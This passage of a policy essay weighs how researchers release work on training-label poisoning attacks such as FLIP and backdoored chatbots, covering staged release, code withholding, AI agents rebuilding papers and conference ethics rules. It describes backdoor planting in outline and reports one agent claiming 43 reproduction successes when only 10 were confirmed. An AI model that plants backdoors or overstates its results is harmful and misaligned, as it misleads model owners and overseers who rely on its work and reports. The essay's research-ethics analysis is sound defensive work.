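These results probably make detection look easier than it is. To make the backdoors strong, the organisers mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had found necessary. The two best teams also compared the five chatbots to see which words training had affected most. An owner who suspects a backdoor usually has only one model to examine, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge.

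Access to a poisoned chatbot does little to help a dishonest annotator poison another one. A contest that releases poisoned chatbots can therefore support research on detection without showing people how to carry out the attack, although in this contest the attack code was already public.

Keeping a contest's answers secret is harder when the attack corrupts labels. Anyone can download the correct labels for CIFAR-10 and see which ones the attacker changed. A contest for label audits would need new images whose correct labels have not been published, or its organisers would have to run each entrant's program on private data.

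### Delay, requests and vetted access

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known attempt to publish a risky AI system in stages. In February 2019, OpenAI described the language model but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it shared the full model with a few research groups and watched for misuse, but reported no strong evidence of any.

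Two recent computer science graduates published their own model of the same size in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. The delay didn't keep determined people from getting such a model for very long, but it gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the caution worked or that it was unnecessary.

FLIP has no smaller version to release, but an author could release its parts in stages, starting with the warning and an audit, then the method, and finally the code. This would be worthwhile if dataset owners checked their labels between stages. If nobody acted on the warning, the delay would mostly hold up research.

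Authors can also release material on request. Jha and colleagues offer a fuller, messier version of their code this way, although the public version already covers the whole attack. An author who wanted to use requests as a safeguard would have to decide whom to refuse, which is hard because a dishonest engineer at a labelling firm could have a real company email address and a good reason to study label attacks.

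Vetted access means that someone checks each applicant's identity and purpose. One experiment by Heldt and colleagues used an OpenAI model through the company's access programme for cybersecurity work. A large company can run such a programme itself, but a doctoral student who expects to leave in two years would need a university or a computer emergency response team to run it.

Heldt and colleagues also protected the owners of unpatched software by identifying it only by letters. Researchers can't take this precaution with a general attack on training labels, because it doesn't target a particular product.

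An author could also publish a detection tool and keep the whole attack secret. Owners could use an audit like Dey and Islam's without knowing how FLIP works, but they would have to trust the author's figures for how well the tool detects the attack. Two of the three defences that Jha and colleagues tried failed against FLIP's stronger triggers. An independent group could test the tool and publish the result, but it would need access to the attack.

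### The dispute over code

Lent and colleagues recommend releasing proof-of-concept code when appropriate. They argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are busy and need clear material. They found that 36% of the 80 papers they surveyed were in effect closed-source, including papers with broken links or empty repositories. They point out that security researchers have largely rejected secrecy as a defence because it is hard to maintain and makes people feel safer than they are.

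They add that authors who withhold code should explain why and ask themselves whether to publish the attack at all. This is a fair challenge to anyone who publishes a complete description of an attack and withholds only the code.

The opposing view is that finished material helps the least skilled people most. Pan and colleagues give a version of this reason, saying they withheld whatever would "most directly lower the cost of real-world misuse". A criminal who can rebuild an attack doesn't need the code, but many people can't rebuild one.

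Both views can be right because they concern different attackers. Withholding FLIP's code would mainly hinder annotators who can't program, and only as long as AI agents can't do the programming for them.

### How well AI agents rebuild published methods

In *RECLAIM* (2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues gave four AI agents 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. Each agent had to reproduce one main result from each paper, using the paper and whatever its authors had released. A separate language model checked the evidence.

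| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained models | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained models | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Each row covers different papers, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. For example, authors who don't release code may also describe their methods less carefully. But the gap is large enough to suggest that withholding code makes a method considerably harder to use.

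An attempt cost about $12 on average, so an attacker could afford to repeat it. If each attempt without code independently had a 15% chance of success, five attempts would cost about $60 and have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because an agent that misreads a vague passage once may misread it again.

Other features of the test understate what an attacker's agents could do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. They also required a result close to the published number, whereas a dishonest annotator might be content with a backdoor that works 80% of the time instead of 99%. Agents did better on papers whose experiments, like FLIP's, need little computing power.

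Results from other fields are similar. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent set-ups on 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. The best set-up earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. Agents often built a plausible model but failed to show that it was correct.

AI systems may get better at filling gaps in a paper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to direct a much larger coding agent. The pair had an hour to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the original. On 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside the small model's training, the pair did better than leading coding agents working alone. The agents had internet access and worked from well-known papers, so they may sometimes have found existing code. Still, the results suggest that an AI system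 can learn some of the judgement this work requires.

Agents are already much better at attacking known software flaws, as tests by Heldt and colleagues showed, although the agents in those tests started with the details of a crash. Lent and colleagues' claim that attackers will rebuild what authors withhold is therefore more convincing for software, the field their advice comes from, than for attacks on training data.

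### What this means for withholding code

A skilled attacker loses little if the author withholds the code, because he can have an agent write a first version and correct its mistakes himself. Salunkhe and colleagues found that successful agents checked each rebuilt component against a number in the paper before using much computing power, and a competent programmer would know to do the same.

Unskilled annotators would have the most trouble using an agent to reproduce an attack from a paper. The agents' most common mistake was to write a method without checking any part of it against the paper, and an unskilled annotator wouldn't know to ask for a check. He also couldn't rely on an agent's report of its results, because one of the four agents claimed 43 successes and the grader confirmed only 10.

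A malicious annotator who can't program would have a much better chance of carrying out the attack with the released code. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly solved an older benchmark in which agents rerun code known to work. Xu and colleagues used FLIP's code in their own experiments, so it does work. An agent could probably rerun it for the annotator, although adapting it to a private dataset would be harder. The annotator would still need to see much of the dataset and control enough labels.

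A defender without the code faces the same difficulties as an attacker but needs a more faithful copy. A weak copy leaves an attacker with a weak attack, but testing a defence against one may lead an owner to trust a defence that fails against the real attack. Dey and Islam had only a weak copy of the attack with FLIP's conspicuous trigger and avoided this error by drawing no conclusions from it, so owners still don't know whether the audit would help against that trigger.

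As agents get better at writing code from a description, publishing a complete method will become more like publishing the code. Jha and colleagues print the central procedure step by step and recommend values for its main settings, so withholding only their program would have been a modest barrier, and better agents would lower it further. A lasting restriction would require leaving out part of the method, which would also make it hard for other researchers to judge the work.

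### The cost of results nobody can check

Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier project that tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without their authors' code and succeeded for 162. When a reproduction fails, it can be hard to tell whether the paper was wrong or the person reproducing it made a mistake. Salunkhe and colleagues had the same difficulty with 76 of their own runs, in which an agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number.

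Model owners may pay for protection against an exaggerated attack, or ignore a real one because a failed attempt to reproduce it made it seem harmless. An author who withholds code could let an independent laboratory run the attack and publish the results. Other researchers could then trust the findings more, but they still couldn't use the attack to compare defences.

For attacks like FLIP, releasing many sets of corrupted labels would solve much of this problem. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there are 90 ways to make a model mistake one class for another. Using the version of FLIP that needs less compute, an author could make labels for all 90 in under 90 GPU-hours. Defenders could then test against hard pairs, such as dogs and cats, as well as easy ones. The labels would be of little use to a dishonest annotator, because they are for pictures that nobody is paying him to label.

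Researchers need the program that generates the labels, not just ready-made labels, to test a new defence against an attacker who adapts to it. The author could give the program to a few vetted researchers while platforms and buyers check their data, then publish the program.

The case for restricting code is stronger for an attack like Xu and colleagues', which a lone annotator could use after seeing a tenth of the data. An author who restricts code should set a release date and leave a copy with an institution that will honour that date. Otherwise, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent because students graduate, links break and nobody remembers to lift it.

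## What ethics rules require and what attack papers do

Few people oversee an author's decision about what to release and when. University review boards mostly look at research on human participants, so a study that corrupts the labels of public images may never reach one. In practice, the main outside check is the conference that publishes the paper. The leading security conferences have tightened their ethics rules since 2022, partly because of an experiment on the Linux kernel that went badly wrong. Most refer authors to the principles in the Menlo Report.

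### The Menlo Report

The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 to adapt the ethics of medical research to computing. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, explain that computing experiments often run faster and on a larger scale than medical ones and can harm people who never took part. The department has since archived the report without replacing it, but conferences still use its four principles.

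| Principle | What researchers should do | Question for a study of corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get informed consent and protect vulnerable people | Do the workers and customers know they are part of an experiment? |
| Beneficence | Weigh harms against benefits and reduce the harms | How much would the paper help a dishonest annotator, and what would it offer defenders? |
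| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Would honest annotators lose pay or privacy to make model owners safer? |
| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law and be open about methods | Would wrong labels break a contract or a platform's terms? |

Jha and colleagues changed copies of public labels on their own computers. Nobody labelled pictures for them, and no company trained a product on the changed labels. Such an experiment harms nobody while it is being run, so it raises few problems with consent or the law. Beneficence is harder to satisfy, because the harm would come from what readers do with the paper.

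The principles can also conflict. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers. One thought it could be unethical to avoid a little harm if causing it would do a lot of good. Another would never run a study without consent, because everybody has a right to know they are in one. These two would probably disagree about whether to deceive a few platform workers to test a defence.

### The "hypocrite commits"

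In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software, which anyone can offer to improve. They sent patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The patches appeared to fix small bugs but would also have introduced security flaws, and the researchers called them "hypocrite commits". The developers did not know they were part of an experiment. The researchers later said they had stepped in before any flawed patch could enter the kernel.

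The researchers had not asked their university's review board for approval before the experiment. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers were advised during peer review to contact the board, which then decided that the study had no human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the four leading security conferences, accepted the paper for 2021. Kernel developers objected strongly when they learned of the experiment. In April 2021, one of the most senior developers banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

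The study tested whether people would notice a flaw, and those people spent their working time on patches meant to deceive them. The board may have thought of it as a test of software, which would explain its decision. A finding of "no human subjects" means that the official rules for research on people don't apply, but it doesn't establish whether the study could hurt anyone.

In 2022, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the field about such changes for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Nine of them mentioned the kernel paper as a reason for the new attention to ethics, although a senior researcher called it only "a catalyst" and gave more weight to changes in society.

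These committees can only make recommendations to the conference's programme chairs, who decide whether to reject a paper, accept it, or publish it with a statement about the ethical concerns. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and put questions to the authors. The authors have finished their experiments by then, so it is too late for the committee to prevent any harm from them.

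### Testing an attack on a live labelling platform

A live test of FLIP could repeat the kernel researchers' mistake almost exactly. Researchers could join a labelling platform as ordinary workers and mislabel a customer's pictures to see whether anyone notices. They could describe this as a test of quality control, and a review board might again decide that it involved no human subjects. But the customer would pay for false labels and perhaps train a model on them.

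Honest workers could suffer too, losing pay for correct work if the researchers outvoted them and the customer paid only for majority answers.

This test would be worse than the kernel experiment in one respect, because the kernel researchers could follow each patch and try to stop it. A worker usually can't withdraw a label after submitting it, and may not know who bought it.

Safer designs can answer most of the same questions, and the safest is a simulation. Some public datasets include every worker's answer for each picture, so researchers can replace a few real votes with simulated colluders' votes and see which label the majority chooses. Nobody has tested FLIP against majority voting, and a simulation could do so without deceiving anyone.

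A simulation can't show whether real workers or managers would become suspicious. Researchers could test this by buying labels for their own pictures and having assistants play the colluders. They would pay every worker in full regardless of the vote, explain the deception afterwards and delete the labels. USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, asks authors to consider carefully whether deception is necessary and, in general, to debrief participants even if the deception was mild.

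Researchers could also get a labelling firm's permission to run a test. A few managers would know about it and remove the wrong labels before delivery. The kernel researchers could have arranged something similar with one or two senior developers. The firm might not want a bad result published, so the researchers should secure the right to publish before they start.

Other studies have used similar precautions. Lent and colleagues describe a team that planted invented personal details in a training set to study how models leak private data, so that a successful attack would expose nobody. Another team scanned Ukrainian infrastructure during the war. It let network users opt out, made sure the scans did not interrupt traffic, and worked with a non-governmental organisation to tell the authorities what it found.

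USENIX also warns authors that earlier experiments on live systems don't automatically justify new ones. It asks them to consider other methods "even if these are more difficult to carry out". The designs above all take more work than joining a platform and deliberately giving wrong answers.

### What conferences ask in 2026

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Every paper for its August 2026 meeting needed an "Ethical Considerations" appendix of up to one page. By default, authors had to list everyone their work might affect, including themselves, and explain what the experiments and the publication could do to each. They also had to say which harms they had reduced and which remained.

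Authors also had to justify doing the research separately from publishing it. Separate justifications suit attacks on labels, because an attack that can be tested harmlessly can still cause harm once published. USENIX reminds authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes "not to do the research or not to publish the research".

The guidelines are fairly vague about misuse. They give examples of work that helps both attackers and defenders, such as better tools for finding bugs, and tell researchers to "think broadly about both the positive and negative potential impacts". They do not set a level of danger above which authors should withhold material.

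The rules are much firmer on disclosure. USENIX expects authors to "disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they are discovered" unless they have strong reasons to wait, and to report whom they told and what happened. It may reject a paper if its authors told nobody before submitting it and can't justify the delay. An author who planned to warn labelling platforms on submission day would need to warn them a little earlier. When a flaw affects many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That advice suits a label-only backdoor better than the usual instruction to contact the manufacturer.

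The USENIX timetable leaves plenty of time for an embargo. Papers for the first 2026 round were due on 26 August 2025 and final versions on 15 January 2026. Authors could ask USENIX to withhold an accepted paper until the conference opened on 12 August 2026, almost a year after submission. But USENIX lets authors post a preprint during review, which would end the embargo.

USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, however, requires authors to share their code and data publicly and permanently, or their paper will be rejected, even after conditional acceptance. The 2026 call for papers makes an exception for authors who need "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed", but they must explain this in a second appendix.

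There may never be a date when defences against an attack on labels "are deployed", because each owner has to adopt one separately. An author who uses the exception should therefore name a release date. They should also decide before submitting whether to withhold the code. USENIX makes acceptance conditional on keeping public any material that the authors supplied for review, so they might not be able to withhold code they have already shown to reviewers.

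USENIX can reject a paper without review if the ethics appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Hantke and colleagues report that in the first round of 2025, when an ethics section became mandatory, USENIX rejected more than 20% of submissions, mainly because they didn't have one.

Other conferences ask for less. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated) compares the 2026 rules of several security conferences. The table shows the rules of the four leading conferences. "Conditional" means that a rule applies only to some papers or that the conference only encourages it.

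| Rule | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of everyone affected | Required | – | Conditional | – |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of dual use or misuse | Conditional | – | Conditional | – |
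| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

All four reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply, but none requires every paper to discuss misuse, the main danger of publishing an attack on labels.

Much of the research on labels appears at machine-learning conferences instead, including FLIP, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. NeurIPS began requiring a broader impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, required an impact statement in 2024 but offered a stock sentence to authors who had nothing particular to discuss. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language software, uses a checklist with a question about risks.

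### What authors report

Three surveys have examined what authors write about ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read every paper that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models. Happe and Cito read 54 papers about AI agents that break into computer systems with little human help.

| Papers | Discuss ethics at all | Mention misuse or dual use | Report telling someone about a flaw |
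|---|---|---|---|
| 1,154 on computer security | 315 | – | 257 |
| 80 on language security | 39 | 37% | 0 |
| 54 on offensive AI agents | 37 | 57% | 1 |

In the 2024 survey (first row), 839 papers, or 73%, did not discuss ethics. This is less concerning than it looks, because most of them contained theory, proofs or new designs and did not report a particular flaw or involve people. Of the 116 studies with human participants, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038 papers.

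When security authors did discuss ethics, they often wrote about disclosing a flaw. Only 159 of the 1,154 papers (14%) weighed harms against benefits or described reducing the harms. Focusing on disclosure works poorly for a weakness in training itself, because there may be no single company to tell and the decision to publish depends mainly on who gains more from it.

Of the 80 language papers, 41 had no ethics discussion and none reported coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues partly explain the lack of disclosure by noting that many researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or old public ones, so it wasn't obvious whom to warn. But researchers who attacked newer commercial models didn't say whether they had warned anyone either, though some may have done so. Researchers who wrote about backdoors were the most likely to mention misuse.

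The survey of AI agents is the most useful for judging whether authors who discuss dual use also act on it. Happe and Cito counted a paper as having a concrete countermeasure if its authors disclosed a flaw, restricted access to their system or gave defenders specific advice. Only 8 of the 54 papers (15%) had one, although 31 mentioned dual use. Most papers (91%) described precautions for their own experiments, such as running the agent on an isolated machine, but only 7% weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision.

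A survey of ethics sections can also miss papers that help defenders. FLIP has no ethics section, but it recommends a defence that stopped the attack in tests. That would probably count as a concrete countermeasure by the standard that Happe and Cito use for agents. The recommendation helped defenders more than a page about possible misuse with no tested remedy would have.

### Reading the statements themselves

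Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the new format in *SoK*, which studies attackers who help one another, for example when one poisons the training data so that another can later extract private information more easily. Their ethics statement follows USENIX's guidelines closely. They name the people at risk, including those whose data the model learned from, and admit that their framework "may lower the barrier" for attackers.

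They then say they took three precautions: relying on attacks that were already public, keeping their experiments small, and presenting the work as a way to improve defences. Relying on public attacks limits what an attacker gains from the paper. Presenting the work as defensive does little to prevent misuse, since an attacker can use a method regardless of how the paper describes it. They acknowledge that some risk remains and call it "an inherent trade-off".

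Duddu and colleagues justify their decision to publish by stating that colluding attackers "already exist in practice", but this claim is stronger than the evidence they give for it. The examples of collusion in their introduction come from cryptocurrency fraud and the trade in stolen data, and they describe collusion against machine-learning models only as feasible.

Duddu and colleagues also assert that the benefits outweigh the harms without estimating either, though they identify both carefully. In one experiment, an attack that infers the make-up of a model's training data was right 63% of the time on its own and 88% of the time when aided by another attack. Figures like these would have been a natural starting point for estimating the harm, but the ethics statement contains no numbers.

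Le Mercier and colleagues mainly compare publication with secrecy, but Pan and colleagues say what they withheld and why, so readers can see their choice and disagree with it.

Jha and colleagues could have based a strong statement on their results, which showed how much access an attacker needs and which defence stops FLIP. They would also have had to say that they had not tested that defence on softFLIP. Readers could then have judged whether releasing the code was justified.

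### Whether such statements change anything

Many researchers suspect that mandatory ethics statements are a formality. One person interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues thought that requiring an ethics section in every paper "diminishes the value" of such sections by turning them into boilerplate. Several people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with some authors getting a language model to write the section. Reviewers would have trouble noticing. One reviewer said they can tell whether authors address the ethical issues but not whether the research was ethical.

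Every published statement ends in favour of publishing, but that proves little because researchers who decide against publication never submit a paper. Some of the interviewed researchers had dropped ideas because they couldn't find an ethical way to test them, and a survey of published papers would miss those abandoned studies. Another researcher changed a study of computer networks because even a standard scan might have crashed old equipment.

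These cases show that thinking about ethics early can change research. They are weaker evidence for mandatory statements, since the researchers seem to have acted out of their own concern. The best argument for a requirement is that it reaches people who lack that concern. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors may neglect ethics because they don't realise their work raises ethical questions. The kernel researchers apparently didn't see that they were experimenting on people. If they had listed everyone affected before sending the first patch, the developers would have been at the top of the list.

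Among the agent papers, 52% of those that mentioned dual use included at least general advice for defenders, compared with 9% of those that didn't. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% and 4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a sample. Even the larger gap doesn't show that writing about misuse leads authors to help defenders, because careful authors may do both.

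Considering ethics late is less of a problem for research on label attacks than for experiments on live systems. The kernel experiment took up developers' time while it ran, so an ethics statement written afterwards couldn't have prevented that harm. Most of the possible harm from a label-only backdoor comes after publication, so an author who first considers misuse while filling in the appendix can still warn platforms, test another defence or hold back the code.

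Nobody has yet measured whether the 2026 rules make authors do this. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any. They want conferences to ask authors explicitly under what conditions they will release their work and how defenders can protect themselves. For an attack on labels, conferences could ask for the code's release date and the results of at least one label check, including the cases where it failed.
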